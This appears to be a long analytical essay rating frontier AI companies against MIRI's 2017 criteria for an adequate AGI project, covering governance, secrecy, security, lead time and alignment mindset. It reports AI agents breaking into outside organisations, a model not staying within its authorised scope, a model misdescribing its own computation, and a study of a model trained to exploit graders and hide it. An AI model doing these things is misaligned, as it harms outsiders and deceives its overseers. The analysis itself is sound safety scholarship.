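In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors and owns about a quarter of the shares, and its safety and security committee can halt a release. Ordinary shares replaced the capped returns that Soares had praised in 2023. The nonprofit still formally has the final say, as it did in 2023, but executives can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommended ending that power. Its expert panel also could not tell which internal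 body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment against the executives' wishes.

Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and has to work through the directors it picks. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report in German, calls the trust opaque.

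When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it disclosed that its seven co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that public investors will share the other 49.9 percent, however many shares they buy. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) adds that Anthropic will use an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the board's nominating committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members are the chief executive of Novartis and a former Trump White House official.

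Anthropic's structure should protect it from impatient investors much better than OpenAI's structure protected its board in 2023, but it offers less protection against the founders. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the four board seats that the trust fills was vacant in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, two of them Amodeis. If the two sides split evenly, the chief executive breaks the tie, so the trust has no working majority until it fills the seat. The trust agreement is not public, and loops presumes that it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

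Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether it meets the "adequate" level, because a prospectus cannot show whether the company's seven directors understand alignment. Yudkowsky's "improving" level is easier to check because it calls for a contract that keeps the intellectual property outside the board's control. Neither OpenAI's structure nor Anthropic's includes such a contract.

The US government now also has a say in these decisions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would require official approval before a company releases an advanced model, which would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In June 2026 the government stopped Anthropic from releasing its Mythos model to foreigners, then lifted the ban about two weeks later (NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*). A regulator that can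 block a dangerous release supplies some of what company boards lack. But Yudkowsky was worried about an authority stepping in and undoing the safeguards, and a government with the power to forbid a model may also be able to demand one.

MIRI made little use of this kind of evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares predicted in 2025 that OpenAI and Microsoft would resist a shutdown. The 2023 dispute makes this believable, although the staff and Microsoft were then fighting to keep Altman.

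### Commitment under pressure

A project is adequate on common good commitment if it has an explicit long-run commitment to something like humanity's considered wishes and, in the short run, habitually puts avoiding harm before pursuing whatever seems good. Outsiders can observe the short-run behavior better than the long-run commitment.

The Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a danger line, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's change in February was one of these. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had created a durable replacement.

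Since 2024, the same four companies have also dropped earlier bans on military uses of their models and begun to seek defence partnerships. It is debatable how much this counts against them, since Yudkowsky's criterion does not mention armies. Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons even though, according to NDTV, the Pentagon banned it for a time over disagreements about AI safety. The review panel still criticised the company's "questionable military engagements".

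Then, in August and September 2026, companies stopped work that they wanted to do:

- OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that after the attack on Hugging Face it paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. The pause lasted two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.
- Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
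- In late September OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.
- On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

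These decisions show that frontier companies sometimes give up something they value for the sake of safety. They are also evidence against the scene Yudkowsky imagined at DeepMind in 2022, where managers hear a warning, see rivals close behind and carry on. In September 2026, OpenAI had rivals close behind and still withdrew a flagship product because of internal tests.

It is unclear how far these four examples count in the companies' favour. The August pauses were short and came after the companies' own systems had harmed outsiders. In each case the company decided when to stop and what would be enough to start again. The shelved release is the best of the four examples, because OpenAI acted on a test result before the public had the model. But OpenAI kept that model from customers without renouncing building a stronger one. Yudkowsky would also want to know what these people would do with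 an AGI that worked, which a pause does not show.

The companies differ a good deal here. The Future of Life Institute's index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure connecting dangerous test results to release decisions. It found that Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy but undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

On this dimension, MIRI has praised some of OpenAI's promises but has also doubted executives' honesty, partly because of private dealings that readers cannot examine.

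### Withheld methods and released weights

Closure is "adequate" when everyone on the project agrees with keeping its ideas secret, and staff learn only what they need to know. The leading American companies have moved toward Yudkowsky's position on closure since 2017, when he complained that Elon Musk had started "an openness fad and an arms race" by helping to found OpenAI on the ideal of openness. OpenAI now withholds the weights of its best models and most details of how it trains them.

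Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes model tables with its analyses that show some of what outsiders don't know. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and calls the estimate likely. Its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 is speculative, and it lists none for GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anybody can download DeepSeek's model, but users can reach the OpenAI and Anthropic models only through services those companies control.

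Several companies release the weights of some models and withhold those of others. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and, two days later, launched GPT-5 without releasing its weights. GPT-5 scored about nine points higher than gpt-oss-120b on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. Z.ai and Moonshot, two other Chinese developers, have released the weights of models much closer to their best. France's Mistral also builds its business on models that users can download and modify.

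Commercial secrecy differs somewhat from what Yudkowsky meant by closure. A company that hides its methods because they are valuable will behave like a closed project while secrecy helps its business, but may stop when publishing would attract staff or customers. Outsiders cannot see whether researchers inside Anthropic or OpenAI work in silos, or whether they agree with the reasons for secrecy. The visible evidence suggests that both companies have passed the "token" level, but it isn't enough to tell whether they are at "improving" or "adequate".

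A company's closure also protects only its own work, so a careful project gains less from secrecy if somebody else soon releases a comparable system to everyone. Meta defended open release in its 2023 safety policy. In April 2026 it offered its Muse Spark model only through its own service, though it still releases the weights of other models.

MIRI argued more concretely about closure than about the other dimensions. Soares objected to companies publishing capabilities research and releasing weights. Outsiders can verify both practices by reading the companies' papers or checking whether the weights can be downloaded. He did not try to show which companies had working silos.

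### Protection against theft

The 2017 standard for opsec is that a major government could not steal the code unnoticed without a nonroutine effort. RAND, an American research institute, later developed a scale that suits this test well. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, defines five security levels according to the attacker a company could probably stop:

| RAND level | Attacker |
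|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who take easy opportunities |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable states, in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

Yudkowsky's "nonroutine effort" falls almost exactly on the line between levels 4 and 5. A project that reaches level 4 would meet that part of his "adequate" standard. Level 5 resembles the military-grade protection he called "excellent" and advised against seeking.

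The companies do not claim to have reached that level of security. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard leaves the most sophisticated state attackers out of scope, which places it around RAND's level 3 at best. In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommends about RAND level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, and about level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These are targets for the future and do not describe Google's current security.

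This falls short of the 2017 standard, but Yudkowsky set that standard for a project that already has a dangerous AGI. A company at level 3 may be protecting its current model adequately. It would fail his test if it reached AGI before level 4. This is a real possibility because screening staff and rebuilding data centres take years.

Thefts from AI companies have already been reported. The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions of its technology, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computing infrastructure. Neither case required a foreign intelligence agency to defeat the company's defences.

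Yudkowsky also wanted the AGI in an airgapped server room and off Amazon's cloud. Anthropic named Amazon its main training partner in 2024, so it fails this requirement if we read it literally. That reading may be too strict, because Gray thought in 2023 that Amazon had more impressive security than either Anthropic or OpenAI. A company that rents computers might lose some control over them but benefit from the cloud provider's security.

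In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and at the end of that month the Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. The harm came from the companies' own systems rather than from intruders, so these incidents provide little evidence about whether a foreign government could copy a model. They do bear on the airgap requirement, because a test environment with no outside connection would have prevented both, and the companies evidently lacked one. If the incidents count as failures of opsec, they are failures of containment, which the 2017 ladder covers only through that requirement.

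RAND's security scale and the companies' own standards support MIRI's conclusion on opsec better than the impressions, policy comparison and ChatGPT email leak that its staff cited.

### A lead of weeks

"Adequate" resources mean a two-year lead over everyone else. In 2017 Yudkowsky thought Demis Hassabis had been explicitly trying to give DeepMind such a lead until Musk's openness set off a race.

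No company has had a two-year lead since at least 2023. Epoch AI tracked which model ranked highest on its capabilities index from the release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Seventeen models took the lead between then and June 2026, and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. A two-year lead would be about fifteen times the median. Even GPT-4's lead was thirteen days short of the one-year lead that Yudkowsky rated only "improving".

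The count exaggerates the turnover between companies because Epoch counts models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so OpenAI was in front for at least 194 days in a row. Epoch also counts any increase in score as a change at the top, and says that several leads would lengthen moderately if it counted only statistically significant changes. Neither correction would bring a lead close to two years. By June 2026 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were effectively tied, scoring 161.3 and 161.0 on the index with margins of error several points wide.

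A careful project would also have to stay ahead of groups that might use any model they can download. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It measured each day's lag by counting back to the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open one. The average lag was four months, up from three in its earlier study. The lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher than the closed model it was catching up with.

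Both figures are probably too low, because developers of open models seem to tune them more aggressively to public tests and closed companies do not always release their strongest systems. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones show. That would raise Epoch's figures to about eight months, or about a year on the stricter test. But private tests may overstate the gap, since people often run open models through outside hosting services that may degrade their performance. Interconnects puts the gap at three to seven months since DeepSeek released its R1 model, and adds that the standard tests use simple setups and leave out the coding tools in which companies train their models.

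These figures may also understate a company's lead, because they compare only released models and a company may have a much stronger system in-house. If Anthropic or OpenAI had held a model back for six months, its real lead would be longer than its time at the top of the index, perhaps several months instead of weeks. For the lead to reach two years, a company would have to hide an enormous advance from competitors who hire its former staff.

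A short lead is fatal to a project only if the project needs the time. Christiano and others who expect several careful developers to make progress together do not think one of them must finish alone. The lead was essential to the 2017 plan, however, and the evidence against every company is strongest on this dimension.

Oddly, MIRI hardly argued that the companies lack a sufficient lead. *AGI Ruin* contains only a general forecast that rivals would follow within two years, and Soares did not measure any company's lead in his 2023 review.

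### What the independent ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, has issued the broadest recent comparison of the companies. For its index of July 2026, it collected public documents, benchmark results and answers to a survey. Seven experts, among them the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They graded against absolute standards, not on a curve, and each chose how to weigh the indicators. The institute averaged the results and kept the individual grades confidential. The two-page summary from the Future of Life Institute gives the grades, four of whose six areas come closest to MIRI's concerns:

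| Company | Overall (score out of 4.3) | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C- | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | F | D |
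| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- |

Existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could threaten humanity, is the industry's weakest area. Panellists called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate". They acknowledged constructive attempts, such as Google DeepMind's commitments to monitor its models, but objected that detecting a problem does not prevent it.

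"Inadequate" here does not mean below Yudkowsky's "adequate" level, although the judgment sounds like MIRI's and comes from people with no connection to the 2017 document. The governance grade overlaps with trustworthy command, since both concern who can overrule whom. No area covers model theft or the size of a company's lead. The grade for current harms, in which Anthropic again did best, has almost nothing to do with the six dimensions. Information sharing can even work against closure, although Anthropic reveals nothing that would help a rival build AGI when it publishes its system prompts and the rules for its models' behaviour.

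The grades have other limits. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the panel did not consider the break-in at Hugging Face or the pauses and shelved release that followed. According to NDTV, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and a company that discloses little will tend to score badly whatever it does in private. Mistral said the framework does not suit its approach to developing models. The institute's table is a better source for the grades than NDTV's report, which swaps two companies' places by putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth.

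*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a newer tracker that found large differences in how safely leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. These results help anyone deciding which model to deploy, and they strengthen Soares's case against releasing weights. But a company with a weak board and poor security can still make a model that behaves well.

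Better evidence may be coming. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, and a bill before Congress would place government evaluators inside the companies. Auditors with that access could check silos, staff screening and the power to halt a training run, which no panel can grade from public documents.

### What MIRI argued and what it only asserted

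In the table below, "argued" means MIRI's staff gave reasons about particular companies or practices between 2022 and 2025 that an outsider could check. "Asserted only" means they gave a judgment or prediction without such reasons.

| Dimension | What MIRI offered, 2022–2025 | Status | What public evidence suggests in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Approval of two OpenAI directors; a prediction that OpenAI and Microsoft would resist a shutdown | Asserted only | Short of "adequate" as far as outsiders can tell; Anthropic has the strongest structure, with gaps |
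| Common good commitment | Praise for some of OpenAI's promises; doubts about its culture and about executives' honesty | Asserted only | Mixed: weaker pledges, but costly pauses and a shelved release |
| Closure | Reasoned objections to publishing capabilities research and releasing weights | Argued | Leading American companies withhold much; others release strong models; silos are invisible from outside |
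| Opsec | A comparison of company policies; one security flaw in ChatGPT | Argued, on thin evidence | Below the level needed to stop routine theft by major governments |
| Requisite resources (lead) | A general forecast that rivals would follow within two years | Not addressed for any company | Weeks or months, far below two years |

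## Whether alignment mindset can be judged from outside, and what follows if it is missing

The table omits alignment mindset, the ability to foresee new ways alignment can fail and to devise deep remedies. Yudkowsky called it "the real killer", and it is the hardest dimension to check. In 2017 he wrote that he had no instructions for improving on it that would work regardless of who followed them, and that success essentially had to go through trusting him or Soares. The only other person he brought into the comparison was Christiano. Readers who wonder whether DeepMind and OpenAI belonged in "the basement" therefore have to rely on Yudkowsky, who placed them there, unless outsiders can assess alignment mindset themselves.

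### Why companies hire the wrong expert

Yudkowsky had a general reason to think they do not, which he calls the Design Paradox, after the essayist and startup investor Paul Graham. In *Great Hackers*, Graham (2004) asked how a company without taste could hire a great designer. Its managers lack the taste to judge a portfolio, and Graham did not trust awards or previous jobs either. Tilkov (2004), in *Graham on Great Hackers*, thought this one of Graham's weaker essays but found the paragraph about hiring designers fascinating.

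Hiring programmers poses the same problem. Graham (2006), in *The 18 Mistakes That Kill Startups*, blamed bad programmers for killing most of the online shopping startups of the 1990s. Their founders were business people who hired whoever looked qualified on paper and could not understand why competitors moved so much faster. Graham did not think such founders could solve this, because even if a good programmer did the hiring, the founder would first have to recognise that programmer.

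In MIRI's second security dialogue, Amber has invested in drones that will buy and sell goods in poor countries. The project is run by a Mr. Topaz, who sees no security problem. Amber protests to her friend Coral, an expert, that he has made real advances in drone technology. Coral replies that security mindset is a separate talent from intelligence or programming skill. When Amber considers funding a safer competitor, Coral doubts that Amber could pick the right person to run it. She says that Samsung, similarly, could never hire its own Steve Jobs, because it would end up with a man in a suit who was good at imitating Jobs in front of executives who couldn't tell the difference.

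People who have part of the skill can misjudge it too. MIRI divides security mindset into "ordinary paranoia", which many programmers have, and a harder component. Someone with only ordinary paranoia may feel much safer than they are.

Items 39 to 41 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* make the same argument about alignment and give a good reason to think it is an especially bad case. Most acknowledged geniuses work in fields with tight feedback loops, where people soon learn whether a result is good, as an engineer does by switching on a new chip. Nobody can test an alignment plan by switching on a superintelligence and then revise the plan if it fails. Reputations in such a field may depend more on arguing well than on being right. Yudkowsky and Christiano have spent years thinking about alignment and still reject each other's central ideas, and no experiment has settled the matter. One would expect such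 a lasting disagreement if the field has no dependable way to recognise good work.

### What non-experts can test

In *Just hiring people is sometimes still actually possible*, the forum author lc argues that people invoke the paradox far too often. Even in computer security, which looks like a perfect example of it, executives with no technical skill can pay a firm to attack their systems and report what it finds in language that a smart non-expert can follow. If the first firm is no good, they can try others until one finds real holes. Almost every Fortune 500 company regularly hires such firms. In lc's experience, companies with poor security usually suffer from bad leadership or indifference, and could find the right people if they cared enough.

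This works because the hired attackers resemble the criminals who will come later. But no tester resembles a superintelligence, and a company that fails against a real one may not get another chance. lc accepts this, and cites alignment as one of the probably rare cases where failure is irrecoverable and the paradox is a pressing problem.

Two readers of lc's post raised further difficulties. One thought that checks such as hiring attackers and watching for gamed measurements themselves require skill, though that skill carries over between fields. Another said that Samsung probably does employ good designers, and that its trouble is that it cannot give them the power to decide how the product looks. The same could be true of an AI company with brilliant safety researchers.

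### A verdict that outsiders cannot check

The paradox also makes Yudkowsky's own judgment hard to use. If people without alignment mindset cannot recognise it, they cannot tell whether DeepMind's safety lead has it, or whether Yudkowsky does. Someone with a rare gift for seeing lethal flaws would dismiss most plans he read, but so would someone who merely believed he had that gift. Taken by itself, the paradox gives outsiders a reason to be unsure about everyone, not to conclude that the companies fail.

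Yudkowsky conceded in item 41 of his list that some of his analysis must be mistaken, and said that finding and fixing the mistakes takes the same ability as writing the list. This could serve as a test, since anyone who corrected him would show that they had that ability. Christiano tried to correct him at length within weeks. But the test still depends on Yudkowsky's own judgment if he has to decide whether the corrections are good.

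Graham and Coral each suggest relying on people whose judgment has already been tested in practice. Graham tells founders who can't choose a programming platform to see what a top computer science department uses for its research. Coral would accept a project leader vouched for by Bruce Schneier, whose reputation comes from a field where experts break one another's systems in public. Alignment doesn't yet have anyone whose reputation has been tested in a similar way. Yudkowsky and Soares regard their own past research as a failure, which is no disgrace on a problem this hard, but they can't point to a success either.

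MIRI used an ordinary work sample for some of its hiring. In the comments on the six dimensions, Bensinger wrote that MIRI needed executives who could run large alignment projects mostly by themselves, and that candidates could best prove their ability on a data-gathering effort called the Visible Thoughts Project. People with new research ideas were to post them publicly so that MIRI could judge them. An outsider can examine a candidate's work on the project, but the judgment of research ideas again depends on MIRI's taste.

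It is easier to see that somebody lacks alignment mindset than to certify that they have it. Coral concludes that Mr. Topaz lacks the mindset without meeting him, because he said that of course his company won't program the drones to give money to just anyone. She takes this to show that he imagines how the system will work and never how it might fail. An AI executive who said "we won't train it to lie" would be making the same mistake.

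The leading companies no longer talk like Topaz. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper includes plans for the case where training has failed and the model is untrustworthy, and OpenAI's proposal on safety cases starts from the possibility that models will cheat and attack their own sandboxes. This is good evidence of ordinary paranoia at both companies, but it doesn't show whether anyone there has the harder half of alignment mindset.

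### Assumptions, predictions and planted flaws

A few better tests follow from what MIRI and its critics have written. None of them requires the examiner to have alignment mindset.

Coral tells Amber that every startup's business plan turns out to be wrong and that startups need one anyway. Writing it down shows whether success is possible at all, which beliefs to test first, and which results should cause alarm. The 2017 strategy text similarly asks developers to state and check every basic assumption behind their safety case. Google DeepMind has stated one such assumption, "approximate continuity". An outsider could then ask how large a jump in capability would make the company abandon it, who is watching for one, and what they would do the week it happened. Amodei has promised to stop if he concludes that AI cannot be built safely, but the promise doesn't specify what results would lead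 him to that conclusion. In item 42, Yudkowsky complained that relatively few organisations even realise they should produce "a pretend plan" to look better. An assumption with a number attached is harder to fake than such a plan, because outsiders can see if the number turns out to be wrong.

Before each large training run, a company could give an outside body a sealed list of the ways it expects the model to misbehave, with a probability for each. The outside body would later open the list and score it against what the model did. A list from OpenAI in the spring of 2026 would have shown whether anyone there foresaw that its agents might attack Hugging Face.

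Item 13 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* argues that a good score would still not be enough. Developers who foresee a problem can try to provoke it early, in a weak model, and study it there. But they have to foresee all the dangerous problems, provoke each one in the right form, and find remedies that still work in a much stronger system. Yudkowsky's example is a model deceiving its operators. If deception is about halfway through the order in which these problems appear, around half of superintelligence's alignment problems first appear after models have started to deceive people. A company could therefore have an excellent record on the earlier problems without having been tested on the later ones. Yudkowsky's direst predictions also mostly concern systems that do not exist yet, so he could be right without having a strong record beforehand.

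Someone who hides a flaw in a model on purpose can judge whether others have found it without any special talent. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that grade AI answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of them had access to the model's internals and training data, and found the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model, and did not find it.

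This comes closest to lc's penetration test. It has the same weakness, since people can only plant flaws they have thought of. It also tests whether someone can detect flaws, whereas Yudkowsky wanted someone who can invent a deep remedy.

If the companies want AI to do alignment research, they will need some test of this kind for machines as well as people. OpenAI's 2023 experiment with a weak supervisor and a strong model used tasks with known answers, so the researchers could measure how well it went. If an automated researcher proposed a way to align superintelligence, there would be no known answer to check the proposal against. The company would be in the position of Graham's business founders, except that the AI would be much more persuasive than the applicants they had to judge.

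Outsiders can judge one part of this dimension by looking at who wins internal arguments about safety. An adequate technical lead has effectively unlimited political capital, and Coral thinks an adviser is useless if she has to win an argument every time she wants a risky feature switched off by default. Leike left OpenAI in 2024 complaining that he could not get enough computing power for his team, so OpenAI fell short of "adequate" then whether or not he had the right mindset. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 suggests that people worried about safety can now win an important argument there, though it does not show that they would win the next one.

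### How much of a model developers can explain

The most demanding test comes from MIRI's 2017 standard for a "white-boxed" system, whose developers can explain what each part of it is computing.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) showed how far researchers had got in tracing how a model reaches its answers. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found an intermediate step that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the representation of California, the model answered Sacramento, which showed that the step helped produce the answer. When the model added 36 and 59, it estimated the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. Asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools, so a developer who relied on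 its explanation would have been wrong about how it added the numbers.

These explanations describe computations the model actually performs, which is more than Yudkowsky seemed to expect when he wrote in item 25 that nobody has any idea what is going on inside. But the method gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours to analyse, and the explanation covered only a fraction of what the model computed. In 2026, Amodei admitted that developers understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside their models.

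The companies' own evidence shows that no frontier company passes this test. But MIRI listed this kind of understanding separately from the requirements for an adequate project, so failing the test does not prove that nobody at Anthropic has alignment mindset. It does show that Anthropic builds systems it cannot explain. Yudkowsky would say that a leader with the right mindset would refuse to build such systems, at least beyond some level of capability, while Anthropic would say that it has to build them to learn how to explain them.

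Better tools would also solve only part of the problem. Yudkowsky points out in item 26 that knowing a medium-strength model is planning to kill people does not tell anyone how to build a stronger one that does not plan to.

### From an inadequate project to a catastrophe

Even if every company failed every one of these tests, a catastrophe would follow only with further premises. *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* (Bensinger, 2023) explains which premises Bensinger relies on. He was answering Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a funder of AI safety work, who thought MIRI's case was almost more about sociology than computer science. Moskovitz took MIRI to be saying that people won't react in time, won't coordinate and won't give up rewards to reduce a risk. He thought this reliance on sociology made MIRI seem overconfident, since few people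 believe that sociology is predictable.

Bensinger replied that he needs only weak claims about society. One is that if fifty random large AI companies could use dangerous AGI, at least one would. Another is that humanity does not reliably increase its efforts in proportion to how important and difficult a problem is. His strong claims are that alignment is very hard, and that "deployment", the problem of getting through the period when many people could build a catastrophic AGI, is hard or requires very unusual measures.

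The claim about fifty companies assumes little, partly because fifty is a large number. Suppose, for illustration, that each company has an independent 5 percent chance of using the technology recklessly. With fifty companies, there is about a 92 percent chance that at least one does. With six, the number in *AGI Ruin* once five others have caught up with the leader, the chance is about 26 percent. How many companies get that far depends on regulation, secrecy and whether anyone publishes the weights. Moskovitz similarly said that race dynamics and open-sourcing are part of society's response, and Bensinger agreed that such things matter somewhat. Two people who disagree about how readily Larry Page or Mark Zuckerberg would endanger the world might disagree about whether a good project has eight months or twelve to carry out a pivotal act.

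The researcher Stefan Schubert argued that nobody should be very confident that AI will ruin the world, because that depends on how society responds, which nobody knows. Bensinger accepted much of this. He called uncertainty about society one of his largest reasons for hope, and thought uncertainty about alignment might be a larger one, because no amount of failed research can rule out that somebody will have a brilliant idea tomorrow. But he thought a good outcome needs many things to go right together, in ways civilisation has never managed, and that he could predict failure without knowing how events would unfold. A public panic might delay superintelligence by five years, or even twenty, but he would still expect a catastrophe if it came in 2055 instead of 2035.

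That last prediction depends heavily on how hard alignment is. Someone who thinks twenty more years of research would probably solve the problem can agree with Bensinger about society and reach the opposite conclusion. He cited the six dimensions in this post to explain in detail why deployment is so hard. Used that way, they describe how much has to go right, but they cannot establish that alignment is hard enough to make every shortfall fatal.

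*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* says that humanity probably survives if people can handle alignment by trying designs, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. A company without alignment mindset would do badly in such a world, but it could correct its mistakes. Karnofsky assumed something similar when he wrote in *Success without dignity* that his hopeful story "won't have security mindset".

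### How much adequacy is worth

Some invented numbers make the difference clear. Let *a* be the chance that humanity survives if an adequate project leads the field, *b* the chance if none does, and *q* the probability that an adequate project leads. The overall chance of survival is

*S* = *b* + *q*(*a* − *b*).

MIRI judges that no project is adequate and doubts that one will appear. This amounts to claiming that *q* is close to zero, which would make *S* close to *b*, but the verdict does not include an estimate of *b*.

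The table works through two cases. All the survival figures are made up, and nobody at MIRI or the companies has endorsed them.

| | Pessimistic example | Optimistic example |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without an adequate project (*b*) | 0.5% | 50% |
| Survival with one (*a*) | 5% | 90% |
| Gain from adequacy, in percentage points | 4.5 | 40 |
| Gain from adequacy, in bits of log-odds | 3.4 | 3.2 |
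| Survival if *q* rises from 0 to 10% | 0.95% | 54% |

The judgment that no frontier AI company is operationally adequate is true in both the pessimistic and the optimistic example. In the pessimistic example, an adequate project makes survival ten times as likely, but humanity still almost certainly dies. In the optimistic example, an adequate project cuts the risk of catastrophe from 50 percent to 10 percent. That is an excellent reason to want one, but humanity still has an even chance of avoiding catastrophe without it.

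Yudkowsky measures dignity in bits, which hides this difference. By that measure, adequacy is worth slightly more in the pessimistic example, although it adds almost nine times as many percentage points in the optimistic one. Someone who gives the two examples equal weight should expect adequacy to add about 22 points, 20 of them from the optimistic example. Most of the value of improving the companies therefore comes from cases where MIRI is too pessimistic about them.

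The numbers also help explain why MIRI turned from seeking adequate projects to seeking a halt. Suppose a successful halt would guarantee survival and a failed attempt would change nothing. Both assumptions favor a halt. In the pessimistic example, a 10 percent chance of a halt adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of survival, while a 10 percent chance of an adequate project adds less than half a point. Reform would have to be about 22 times as likely to succeed as a halt to add more. In the optimistic example, the halt adds 5 points and the adequate project adds 4, so anyone who thinks reform is even one and a half times as likely to succeed should work on the companies first.
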